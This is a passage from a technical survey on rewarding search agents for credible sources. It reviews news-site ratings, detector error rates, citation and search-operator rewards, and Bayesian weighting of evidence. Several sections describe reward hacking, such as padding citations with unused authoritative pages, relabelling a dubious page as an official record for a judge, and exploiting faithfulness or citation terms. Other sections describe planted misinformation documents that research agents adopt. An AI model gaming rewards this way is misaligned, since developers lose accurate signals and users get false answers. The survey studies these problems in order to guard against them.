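Only 40.9% of the sites received a rating from all nine models. Larger models more often declined to rate little-known sites, while smaller models tended to guess. Five models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Seven models rated left-leaning American outlets more favourably than right-leaning ones, relative to the expert ratings. Telling a model to answer as a Republican or a Democrat usually moved its ratings towards that side, and telling it to answer as an independent reduced the slant.

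Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of news outlets' homepages and compared the models' ratings with NewsGuard's. The models recognised 85–97% of the unreliable sites, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rated 32% and 35% of the reliable ones unreliable. The misjudged reliable outlets were most often right-leaning. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar words.

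The homepages added little. Gemini's F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, with 1 the best value) was 0.78 with only the web address and 0.86 with the whole page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address and 0.79 with the page. Much of a model's rating seems to come from recognizing the outlet's name, so ratings should work best for famous outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between one model's internal preference among news brands and the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, but for only eight brands.

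A model's rating of a source may also differ from the source's effect on its answers. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web paragraphs on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed models one paragraph for each side and measured each paragraph's win rate, which is how often the model's answer agreed with it. Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised a paragraph's win rate substantially, while adding scientific references had little effect or slightly lowered it. The models' ratings of how persuasive the same paragraphs were had little relation to the win rates.

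Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and dates, so their models could judge only the text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and products, and varied only the invented source named above each table. Most of the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and both of these to individuals and social media accounts. All of them preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences, which is consistent with the echo experiments described earlier.

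Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference favoured the same source as the models' behaviour, but more strongly. In 38, it favoured the other source. A reward term might train an agent's behaviour to fit its stated ratings, but a developer couldn't check whether the training had worked by asking the agent which sources it trusts.

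### Labels known by construction

When researchers generate the unreliable pages themselves, they don't need anyone to rate the pages. In Shah and Ozgur's artificial webs, the software labeled certain sites unreliable before it wrote any articles. These labels cover every page of the artificial web but don't extend to real websites.

The labels still need checking, because an invented finding can turn out to be true. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built MisKnow-Agent, which chooses a false conclusion for a research task and writes documents that support it. Each document carries the name of an institution with high, medium or low authority, and takes the form of a research paper, news article, blog or social media post. Five institutions at each level, four formats and 100 tasks give 6,000 combinations. Five language models with search access checked every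 document, and the system rewrote any that at least one model judged to be true. People also audited the false conclusions, and 5,933 documents remained.

Artificial pages can contain giveaways that are unrelated to their reliability. In a pilot for MisKnow-Agent, one model switched from English to Chinese mid-document, and another added a named author without being asked. An agent trained on such pages might learn to distrust these quirks and score well on the artificial web without improving on the real one. Yang and colleagues guarded against this in their echo experiments by also planting a version of the same text that gave the right answer.

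### What the number should mean

All of these methods can give a site an accurate score and still mislead an agent about a particular page.

A source's credibility depends on the subject. *SciLens* (2019) combined two lists that rate outlets on their science coverage. The New York Times had a medium reputation on both, below The Atlantic and above the Daily Mail, but NewsGuard gives the newspaper its maximum score. A reward term based on NewsGuard's general score would encourage an agent to trust the newspaper as much on climate science as on an election result.

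An article's quality can also differ from that of the site that carries it. Lin and colleagues note that low-quality sites often reprint accurate reports from agencies such as the Associated Press, and that good sites publish some slanted articles. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) calls ratings of single articles preferable but uses site ratings, because nobody can grade tens of thousands of articles by hand.

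Obscure pages are harder to score. The primary evidence for a birthplace may be a scanned register on a county website that no expert has rated and no language model recognises. A default score of 0 for such pages penalises the agent for finding the best evidence available, while a default of 0.5 gives the hotel's brand-new domain a better score than Breitbart. Leaving unrated pages out of the calculation lets the agent rely on any of them without penalty.

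On contested questions, people disagree about who should rate sources. In the aspartame example from Wan and colleagues, a paragraph from Medical News Today supports a link to cancer, and one from Reuters argues against it. Reuters has a combined score of 1.00, but its paragraph consists largely of quotations from trade associations for sweeteners and soft drinks. The score reflects how well Reuters reports what people said, while the agent needs an estimate of how credible those trade associations are.

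Politics raises the same difficulty. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* found a correlation of −0.35 between the combined score and how far a site's audience leans to the right. Right-leaning sites may be less accurate on average, or the raters may lean to the left, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to all six sources would remain in their combined score. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt compare models' ratings of 47 outlets with ratings by experts and by people from different political camps. This can show whose judgement a score resembles, but a developer still has to choose whose judgement to use.

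### How often a warning is wrong

Bad pages are a small minority of ordinary search results, so even a good detector is wrong most of the times it flags a page. Suppose that 4.3% of 1,000 results are bad, the share of probable content farms in the SafeSearch sample described earlier, and that a detector is right 90% of the time on both good and bad pages. It would correctly flag about 39 bad pages and wrongly flag about 96 good ones.

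| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad pages | 38.7 | 4.3 | 43 |
| Sound pages | 95.7 | 861.3 | 957 |
| All pages | 134.4 | 865.6 | 1,000 |

Only 38.7 of the 134.4 flagged pages, about 29%, are bad. A reward term that penalises the use of flagged pages would therefore penalise the use of sound pages 71% of the time. If the detector wrongly flagged a third of sound pages, as the two weakest models in Loru and colleagues' test did with reliable news outlets, only about 11% of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about 4% of sound pages.

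A detector that penalizes 90% of bad pages and 10% of sound ones can still be useful for training, because an agent improves its expected reward when it replaces a bad page with a sound one. If the detector's mistakes were random, they would add noise that would average out over enough training questions.

The mistakes in the studies above fall more often on right-leaning outlets, and probably on little-known ones too. Training would reinforce avoiding those pages as steadily as avoiding bad ones, and might also teach the agent to use fewer pages of any kind. A test on equal numbers of good and bad pages would hide this problem, because 90% of the same detector's flags would then be correct.

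### When the score becomes a target

A credibility score can predict reliability well until there is an incentive to raise it. Reinforcement learning gives the agent that incentive, and the publishers of the pages it reads have it too once many people use the agent.

Suppose the source term is the average score of the pages an agent cites. An agent that takes its answer from the hotel's page, scored 0.1, earns 0.1 if it cites only that page. If it also cites four Reuters articles that it never used, each scored 1.00, the average rises to 0.82, although the answer still rests on the hotel's page. When all the rollouts in a group give the right answer, GRPO reinforces the one with the padded citations most strongly. If the scorer is a language model that reads the agent's reasoning, the agent may learn to call the hotel's page an official record. These are predictions from how the reward works,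 and literature searches found no study that tested them for credibility scores. The next section covers citation rewards, including judges that grade whether a page supports the claim attached to it.

Publishers can raise their scores by copying whatever the scorer looks for. The MisKnow-Agent documents show how much such copying could achieve, because their authority comes entirely from presentation. Zhu and colleagues added the documents to the material available to two open-source research systems, each running on three language models, and to Gemini Deep Research. They measured how often the final report adopted the false conclusion as its own. Adding one document raised the average rate for the open-source systems from zero to 54.7%.

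The table shows percentage adoption rates with three documents. The first three rows are all in the form of research papers, and the last three carry the names of high-authority institutions.

| Presentation | Open-source systems (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution, paper | 61.0 | 54 |
| Medium-authority institution, paper | 57.7 | 46 |
| Low-authority institution, paper | 46.2 | 8 |
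| Blog | 53.0 | 41 |
| News article | 44.0 | 34 |
| Social media post | 37.5 | 28 |

Gemini's resistance to low-authority institutions is roughly what a developer would want from a credibility term, but a publisher could overcome most of it by putting a more impressive name at the top of the page. In the open-source systems, the form of the document mattered more than the institution, and formatting a post as a paper takes little effort. Position in the search results hardly mattered. The average adoption rate was 66.2% for documents at the front and 64.5% for those at the back.

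Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that all five of their checking models had classed as misleading. The three language models in the open-source systems were among those five, so their perfect detection rate is a result of the selection. They still adopted the documents' false conclusions in 50–76% of reports. In SafeSearch, GPT-4.1-mini also recognised bad pages better than it resisted them.

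The experiment is limited evidence about optimisation. Zhu and colleagues gave the agents the documents directly, whereas a real publisher would first have to get them into the search results. None of the tested systems is known to have been trained on a credibility term, and the results don't show that publishers have begun to adapt. They do suggest that rewarding agents for favouring authoritative-looking text would strengthen a preference that is already easy to exploit.

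Scores that use evidence from outside the page are harder to fake. A publisher can write any institution's name on a document but can't put the document on reuters.com, and a good position in the link network takes money or time to acquire. These scores can still be faked, because people sell old domains along with their reputations, and anyone can add text to a well-regarded site that accepts contributions. Language-model ratings may also be vulnerable. Yang and Menczer warn that someone could publish fake reviews of news sites for future models to learn from.

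### Narrower scores and scores that trigger checks

One response to these problems is to score claims instead of sites. This is expensive on the open web, where fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people publish, but during training the developer already knows the right answer to each question. Software can label every retrieved passage by whether it supports that answer, without consulting a rater. Over many questions, the same labels would give each site a record on each subject, so a fan site could earn a high score for perfumes and a low one for birthplaces. (Another approach, covered in a later section, infers reliability from how far sources agree.)

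Claim labels, like an outcome reward, work only for questions with known answers. A page that repeats the right answer gets the same label as the birth record it copies, so these labels can't teach an agent to prefer primary evidence. Subject scores need many examples for each site, and the existing expert versions are very small. One of the science lists that *SciLens* used covers 20 sites.

A score can also be used more modestly, to decide when the agent should check a page. A flagged page then carries no penalty, but the agent must look for independent support before relying on it. In the example of 1,000 results, this would mean about 134 checks. About 96 would be unnecessary, but each would take only a search or two, and the agent would keep the sound pages. Wrongly flagging a good local newspaper would add a little time instead of teaching the agent to avoid it. The agent could also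 still use the birth record, because an unknown site can trigger a check without counting as a bad one.

This arrangement depends on what the check finds. When Zhu and colleagues told one of the open-source systems to treat everything it read as unverified until it found support, adoption of the false conclusions fell from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the language model. A separate agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced adoption to 20–58%. With both defences it was 15–62%, and one model did worse with both than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same material as the original system, so it could find the planted documents again and accept them as support.

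A publisher who imitates a good source well enough will also avoid triggering the check. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring a check whenever an answer relies on a single page, regardless of that page's score.

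## Reward terms for choosing and citing sources

A developer who has some way of judging sources can use it in the reward at two points, when the agent decides where to search and when it decides which pages to cite. Published reward functions seldom include an explicit credibility score at either point. They usually reward behaviour that is easier to check, such as limiting a query to one website or citing a page that contains the claim. Whether the agent learns to prefer reliable sources then depends on how closely that behaviour correlates with reliability.

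### Human raters and convincing references

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) made an early attempt to train a model to give sourced answers. In *WebGPT*, they gave the language model GPT-3 a text-based web browser and trained it to answer open-ended questions. The model first learned to imitate people doing the same task, then improved through human feedback, in which people judge answers and training favours the kind they prefer. It had to collect references while browsing, which made it easier for raters to check the facts.

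Hecate He (2021), writing for the technology site Synced, reports that evaluators looked for answers that were relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a model of human preferences ranked highest. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the reference answers in a dataset of Reddit questions 69% of the time.

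A rater can judge only whether a reference seems trustworthy. Suppose one answer to the birthplace question quotes a scanned county register, and another quotes a well-designed page from the hotel that sells "birthplace" tours. A rater with a few minutes and no knowledge of the singer may prefer the hotel's page, and training would then reinforce citing pages like it. Picking the best of 64 answers adds to this effect, because it selects the answer that the preference model scores highest. Human feedback therefore rewards reliable sources only as far as raters can recognise them. The preference rates can't measure how well raters do this, because they rest on the same kind of judgement.

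### Paying for search operators

A reward can also apply earlier, to the agent's queries. Search engines accept operators, short codes that narrow a search. For example, "site:imdb.com" limits the results to the film database IMDb, and "after:" followed by a date removes older pages. If an agent limits its query to a reliable site, the results won't include the hotel's own pages.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, present WebFilter, a method that rewards a 7-billion-parameter model for using operators in live Google searches. The prompt explains the operators and tells the agent to favour trusted domains such as wikipedia.org and gov.cn. Dai and colleagues found that models rarely used operators when merely instructed to, so they added two terms to the reward. One is a fixed rule that checks whether any query in the rollout contains an operator. The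 other comes from a judge model, which sees the agent's response and the reference answer and gives two verdicts: z is 1 if the answer is right, and c is 1 if the operators improved the search. For a properly formatted rollout, the reward is

r = 0.4z + 0.2c + 0.4F1

Here F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer. It is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the two answers. If the formula gives zero but at least one query contained an operator, the rollout gets 0.1. A badly formatted rollout gets −1. The reward for the birthplace question, whose reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi", works out as follows.

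| Rollout | z | c | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, operators helped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right answer, no operators | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| "Houston", operators didn't help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "Houston", judge thinks operators helped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "Houston", no operators | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Jackson, Mississippi", no operators | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

GRPO rescales rewards within each group of rollouts, so even the small 0.1 reward for using an operator can have a large effect. Dai and colleagues use groups of 16 rollouts. If all 16 give completely wrong answers and only one uses an operator, that rollout has an advantage of 3.87, the same as a single right answer would have in a group where the other 15 earned zero. The agent therefore learns to use operators from questions that are too hard for it to answer. After training with this reward, more than 75% of queries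 contained an operator, compared with fewer than 10% without it.

The effect on accuracy was less consistent. The table shows average word overlap with the reference answers, as a percentage.

| Question set | Neither term | Operator rule | Operator rule and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41.2 | 41.4 | 40.1 |
| TriviaQA | 78.5 | 79.0 | 77.5 |
| HotpotQA | 49.4 | 50.6 | 55.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 55.2 | 59.7 | 60.1 |
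| MuSiQue | 22.7 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Bamboogle | 64.9 | 64.6 | 73.1 |

On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that need web search, the operator rule alone made no difference, and the whole improvement came when Dai and colleagues added the judge. The judge supplies both z and c, and they didn't test either one without the other, so the gain may come entirely from better grading of answers rather than from the verdict on operators. With so few questions, a score near 70% also has a standard error of about four points. The drop of about one point on Natural Questions, where they tested 512 questions, could easily be chance.

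DeepResearcher, which trained on the live web without a reward term for operators, scored 71.0 on Bamboogle and 52.8 on HotpotQA in the same comparison. It did slightly better than WebFilter on TriviaQA and MuSiQue. The operators don't add much to ordinary training on the live web on these questions.

The rule leaves a gap in teaching source credibility because it rewards any search operator, whichever domain the query names. Limiting a search to the hotel's own website satisfies the rule as well as limiting it to Wikipedia. So does joining two words with AND, which has nothing to do with sources. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show how often the agent chose a reliable site. The agent's knowledge of which sites are reliable comes from the prompt and the model's earlier training. One operator in one query is also enough, so an agent could add a restricted query just to earn the reward and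 take its answer from an unrestricted one. The judge may catch this, but because it has the reference answer, it may also approve a restriction to an unreliable site that happened to have the right answer.

Dai and colleagues describe three examples of the agent using search operators sensibly. For a question about film release dates, it searched only IMDb. When results mixed up an astronomer and a psychologist with similar names, it searched again within Wikipedia and found the right person's occupation. When a Wikipedia search found nothing about a product called "1001", it removed the restriction and found the product elsewhere.

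None of these cases involves a false claim, and neither do the main tests, which use ordinary questions and Google results. Dai and colleagues present WebFilter as a defence against misinformation, but they never plant any to test it. Restricting the search to Wikipedia would exclude the hotel's website but also the county's birth register, and it would not exclude a false sentence that the hotel had added to a Wikipedia article.

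A developer could close the gap in the rule by making the reward for a site restriction proportional to the named domain's credibility score. This would introduce the coverage and bias problems described in the previous section, so a search of the county's unrated website might receive no reward.

### Paying for citations that support the answer

Citations give a reward something more specific to check. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, which use a rubric (a list of grading criteria) to reward an agent for documenting each link in a long question. These rewards are meant to discourage shortcuts that a reward for correct answers can't detect.

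One training question starts with a charity that raises money for three health organisations. It leads through a hospital, a city, a bus station and a highway to a scenic road, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained only on correct answers recognised the last few clues, looked up the Thousand Islands Parkway in Ontario and gave the correct answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. An outcome reward gives this rollout full marks, even though the agent considered Ottawa and St. Paul in its reasoning and never identified the city as Kingston.

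To score such rollouts more finely, Zhang and colleagues first have a language model split each question into short factual statements, with placeholders for the names the agent has to find. One statement might be that E3, a city, was once a country's capital. After each rollout, the scoring has three steps:

1. A judge model checks which of the hidden names appear in the agent's final response. A statement goes forward only if the response names everything in it.
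2. Software collects the text that the agent retrieved from the pages it cites, and the judge decides whether this text fully supports each remaining statement.
3. Software discards supported statements that don't connect to the final answer through shared names. If the agent proves that Kingston had a great fire but nothing it proves links Kingston to the road, the fire doesn't count.

The rubric score is the share of all the statements that pass the three steps. The reward combines it with correctness:

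r = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (rubric score / highest rubric score in the group)

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table works this out for an invented group of four rollouts on a question with ten statements.

| Answer | Statements proved | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Right | 4 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Right | 2 | 0.775 | 0.31 |
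| Wrong | 6 | 0 | −1.69 |

The rollout with the wrong answer gets no reward for its six proved statements. If that rollout had reached the right answer without proving anything, its reward would have been 0.70, and the four advantages would have been 1.52, 0.17, −0.51 and −1.18. Training would then discourage the two least documented answers even though they were right. A plain outcome reward would have given all four correct answers the same score, so the model would have learned nothing from them.

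Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of difficult search questions. The table shows the percentage of questions the agents answered correctly with a limit of 128,000 tokens, twice the limit in training.

| Agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
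| 4B, outcome reward | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 4B, outcome and rubric | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| 4B, rubric paid for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| 30B, before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| 30B, outcome reward | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| 30B, outcome and rubric | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

Compared with the outcome reward alone, adding the rubric raised the average score by 8.0 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger one. At the training limit of 64,000 tokens, the gains were 5.1 and 2.6 points. During training, agents with only the outcome reward made fewer and fewer searches, while those with the rubric began to search more after an initial decline. This suggests that the agents trained with the rubric learned to keep looking for confirmation, which helps most when the token limit allows more searches.

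Rewarding citations in wrong answers as well as right ones produced worse results than no reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a group contains few right answers, a well-documented wrong one can score above the group's average, so training reinforces it. WebFilter's reward of 0.1 for operators in wrong answers carries the same risk. Raising the rubric's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 also lowered the smaller model's scores on all four sets.

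The experiments also show how agents exploit a citation reward. Without the third step, scores fell to 15.1, 20.8, 47.7 and 44.0, because the agent learned to find things that fitted individual statements but had no connection to its answer. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 cited pages, to stop an agent from citing a huge number on the chance that some provide support.

Even after training with the rubric, the 30-billion-parameter agent proved an average of only 5.2 out of 10.1 statements on BrowseComp questions that all the agents answered correctly. The agent trained on outcomes alone proved 4.0, down from 4.5 before reinforcement learning.

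### Support and credibility

The judge in this method checks whether a cited page supports a statement, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the page is credible. One test question asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a Soviet spy helped with a novel. The agent trained with the rubric correctly answered Australian, and Zhang and colleagues present the rollout as fully solved. However, the agent cites a fan-edited Fandom wiki for the career and arrest of the spy's husband, and a personal blog for how he lost his cover in Shanghai.

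Both pages may be accurate, but the reward gives the agent no reason to look for a better one. The question describes the husband revealing himself to a group of foreign officers, while the blog describes an old acquaintance recognising him. The agent noticed the difference and reasoned, "but we can cite that". An agent that is rewarded for including a citation may learn to accept a page that only roughly matches the question.

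For the birthplace question, the rubric would have two statements: that a certain singer is behind the fragrance Curious, and that she was born in a certain place. An agent that cites an encyclopaedia for the first and the hotel's article for the second has fully documented both. In training, the outcome term would still give it zero, because the developer knows that the birthplace is wrong. After training there is no such check. The agent has practised finding a page that states each claim, and the hotel's article clearly states the wrong birthplace.

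Training can also reward false claims in the middle of a chain. Zhang and colleagues don't require the hidden names in the response to match the true ones, so a statement with a wrong name can still count toward the reward if a misleading page supports it and the final answer is right.

Long questions offer some protection. A false answer to the question about the road would have to fit the charity, the hospital, the city and the highway, so an attacker would need to plant a set of consistent pages. An agent that checks every clue is harder to mislead than one that checks only the last few. Questions with fewer clues give less protection, and most of the questions people have a motive to manipulate, such as which product to buy, have very few. Zhang and colleagues didn't test their agents on planted pages, so the size of the protection is unknown.

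### Faithfulness to what the agent has read

Some rewards depend on how the agent uses a page in its reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that trained agents often don't properly use the passages they have just retrieved. On HotpotQA, a judge model rated only 56% of Search-R1's reasoning after retrieval as faithful to the passages, meaning that the reasoning didn't ignore or contradict them or make unsupported claims.

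Xu and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate the judge and added its verdict to Search-R1's reward with a weight of 0.05. Average faithfulness across seven question sets rose from 61% to 70%, and exact match rose from 0.431 to 0.447. They introduced the new term only after the first pass through the training questions. When they applied it from the start, faithfulness reached 77% but exact match was only 0.433. They interpret this as the model exploiting the faithfulness term at the expense of answering correctly.

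This reward assumes that the passages are right. All of its training and testing used Wikipedia, where agreeing with a passage is nearly always correct. On the open web, a good agent that reads the hotel's article should write that the claim conflicts with other evidence and needs checking. A judge that flags contradictions might penalize this as unfaithful and accept reasoning that repeats the hotel's claim. The judge would need to accept reasoning that describes a passage accurately but disagrees with it.

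In *SOAR*, short for "source-aware reinforcement learning", Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use "source" to mean whether an answer came from the search engine or from the model's own memory, so the name does not refer to source credibility. They target fabrication, in which an agent fails to find the evidence it needs and invents facts instead.

Each time the agent searches, the software also asks the same model, in a separate context that contains only the query, to list what it remembers. The agent then sees both the retrieved passages and the remembered facts, with labels, and must declare "internal" or "external" before it answers. The reward, before a final normalisation, is

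r = 1 × (answer is right) + 0.2 × (format is valid) + 0.1 × (answer appears in the declared source)

If the agent copies the hotel's false birthplace and labels its source "external", it gets 0.2 for format and 0.1 for an accurate label. It would get the same 0.1 for that label if it took the answer from the birth register. The source term therefore rewards the agent for reporting where its answer came from, but doesn't distinguish one web page from another.

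SOAR appears to reduce fabrication. In a 3-billion-parameter model, 16.1% of cases had fabricated evidence with Search-R1, compared with 4.1% with SOAR. Most of that reduction came from showing the two kinds of information separately, since SOAR without the source term had a rate of 6.8%. SOAR's average exact match across seven question sets was 0.414, compared with 0.372 for Search-R1.

Huang and colleagues also tested a different kind of robustness, to misleading passages in the training data. For 5% of the training questions, chosen because the model already knew the answers, they replaced the correct passages with misleading ones. Among the 7-billion-parameter agents, SOAR's average accuracy fell from 0.448 to 0.429 and Search-R1's from 0.415 to 0.376.

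On the corrupted questions, the model's memory was right and the search results were wrong, so relying on memory was correct. Huang and colleagues count it as a failure when this leads agents to rely on memory more often in general, which is reasonable if 95% of search results are good. But continued trust in search results may be a weakness for an agent facing deliberate manipulation. The experiment can't show whether SOAR would resist a planted claim, and Huang and colleagues leave malicious misinformation to future work.

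### An explicit term for trust

One recent paper does put source credibility directly into the reward. Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, trained a router, a model that reads a query and decides which search service should handle it. The services cover eleven areas, including finance, law, patents, genomics and the general web. The router has only 0.6 billion parameters, so that it can choose in about a tenth of a second. It first learned from labelled queries and then from a reward that depends partly on what the chosen service retrieved:

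content reward = α × relevance + (1 − α) × trust

A judge model scores both relevance and trust. Relevance combines how directly and completely the results answer the query, how well they match its meaning and whether they are factually grounded. Kondapalli and colleagues say only that trust "captures source credibility". They then combine the content reward with a more heavily weighted score for choosing a suitable service and search terms. They don't disclose the value of α or the other weights.

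Because the content reward is a weighted sum, high relevance can make up for low trust. Suppose α is 0.7. The hotel's article, written to answer exactly this question, might score 1.0 for relevance and 0.2 for trust, for a reward of 0.76. A biography from a reliable publisher that mentions the birthplace in passing might score 0.6 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.72, so the planted page would win. Multiplying the two scores would give the hotel's article 0.2 and the biography 0.6, since a page would then need both relevance and trust to score well. These numbers are invented, but any additive reward has this problem, because an attacker can usually make a page as relevant as they like.

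The trained router did better than two larger models that Kondapalli and colleagues instructed to do the same job. It scored 0.771 on a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.594 for Amazon Nova Lite and 0.552 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On queries where it avoided a specialised service that seemed to fit the topic, it scored 0.918, compared with 0.539 and 0.490. For example, both larger models sent a query about the structure of a particular protein to the genomics service, while the trained router chose the academic one, which covers structural biology.

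Kondapalli and colleagues don't report training a version of the router without the trust term, so we can't tell whether the term contributed to these results. They also give no ranking score for the router before reinforcement learning, so the effect of the reward as a whole is uncertain too.

The measure is a poor guide to source quality. It compares the order of the ten results with the best possible order of the same ten. If a judge grades all ten as barely relevant, every order is equally good and the score is a perfect 1, the same score that ten excellent sources would get. The judge considers source quality when grading each result, but also relevance and completeness.

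A router also makes a much coarser choice than a search agent does. It can learn that an academic collection tends to be more trustworthy than the general web for a certain kind of query, which is useful because credibility depends on the subject. But once it has chosen the general web, it cannot control whether the answer is based on the hotel's article or the county's register.

### Judges and impressive references

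Most of these rewards use a judge model, and if impressive references sway the judge, the agent will learn to supply them. This is a reasonable worry because, as described in the previous section, impressive names and formats made research agents more likely to adopt false conclusions. However, those agents were writing reports, and the bias may be weaker or stronger when a model grades another model's citations.

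Developers have checked some of their judges against human judgments. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 164 verdicts on whether cited pages supported a statement and found 95.1% correct, though the verdicts came from only ten rollouts. Huang and colleagues agreed with their fabrication judge in 197 of 200 cases. The smaller judge that Xu and colleagues trained matched a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples.

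These samples came from ordinary rollouts, and high accuracy on such a sample doesn't mean a judge is hard to fool. Suppose 1% of an agent's early rollouts cite a famous journal for a claim the journal never made, and the judge always accepts this. The error lowers the judge's measured accuracy by one percentage point. But those rollouts receive too much reward, so training makes them more common, and the judge may be wrong much more often by the end of training. Dai, Zhang, Huang, Kondapalli and their colleagues report no tests on responses with false or purely decorative references.

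A developer could measure the bias by showing a judge the same response and page text twice, once with a famous newspaper's address and once with an unknown blog's. If the judge is deciding whether the page supports the claim, its verdict should not change, because the text is the same. For this task, the developer can fix the bias by hiding names and addresses from the judge. But a judge of credibility needs to know where a page came from, so there the developer has to rely on evidence that the page's publisher doesn't control, such as an outside rating.

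Another remedy is to avoid using a judge where a fixed rule will do. Huang and colleagues compared the two for SOAR's source term, which checks only whether the answer appears in the declared source. Exact matching gave an average accuracy of 0.416, and using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge gave 0.419 at a much higher cost. Exact matching is unaffected by a journal's name, but it will also accept the same words from the hotel's page.

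## Weighing evidence by the reliability and independence of sources

The rewards in the previous section score pages one at a time, but a search agent often finds several pages that disagree. It must then decide how much weight to give each page and whether agreement between pages counts as further evidence. Probability theory gives an exact rule for this, but the rule requires knowing how often each source is right and which sources got their information independently. In practice neither is known, so most research tries to estimate one or the other.

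### Adding up the evidence

Take the claim that the singer in the earlier example was born in McComb, which is either true or false. Before reading anything, the agent gives the claim a probability P, so its odds are P / (1 − P). A source that is right with probability p will support the claim with probability p if the claim is true, and with probability 1 − p if it is false. When the source does support it, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two numbers:

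new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each independent source that supports the claim adds

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

to the log-odds, and each one that denies it subtracts the same amount. This w is the source's reliability weight. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so its support counts against the claim.

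A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. One that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. In the table, the agent starts from even odds. One 90% source supports McComb, and several 60% sources deny it.

| Sources against | Weight for | Weight against | Probability of McComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 2.20 | 1.22 | 73% |
| Eight, independent | 2.20 | 3.24 | 26% |
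| Eight echoes of one source | 2.20 | 0.41 | 86% |

If the eight weak sources are independent, any six of them are enough to outweigh the strong one. If seven of them copied the first, they would have repeated its claim whether or not it was true, so all eight count as one source and the strong source outweighs them.

The result also depends on knowing p. If the strong source is right 80% of the time, its weight is 1.39, and three weak sources nearly cancel it. Weights rise steeply as p approaches 1, from 4.60 at 0.99 to 6.91 at 0.999, so overrating a good source can make it outweigh almost everything else. The rule also assumes that each source is equally reliable whether the claim is true or false, and that the agent didn't select the sources for what they state. An agent that searches for the singer's name together with the hotel's town will mostly find pages that link the two.

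A question about a birthplace has many possible wrong answers. With n equally likely wrong towns, the weight behind a named town becomes ln(np / (1 − p)). If there are ten wrong towns, the strong source has a weight of 4.50 and each weak one 2.71, so two independent weak sources that name the same town outweigh it. Agreement between independent sources is strong evidence because they seldom make the same mistake. Copies repeat the original's mistake, so treating them as independent does even more damage here than in the yes-or-no case.

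Sources can also be partly dependent, for example when two reporters attend the same press conference and then make their own enquiries. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, works this out for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If a share ρ of each report's error variance comes from a common origin, m reports carry as much information as

m_eff = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. For yes-or-no claims this is only a rough guide, but it suggests how fragile the verdict of eight weak sources is. With ρ at 0.1, they are worth 4.7 independent sources, with a combined weight of 1.91, and the single strong source wins again.

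### Estimating reliability from agreement

When nobody supplies p, software can try to infer it from how often sources agree. Computer scientists call this truth discovery. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Give every source the same starting reliability.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and accept the heaviest.
3. Re-estimate each source's reliability as the share of its answers that match the accepted ones.
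4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

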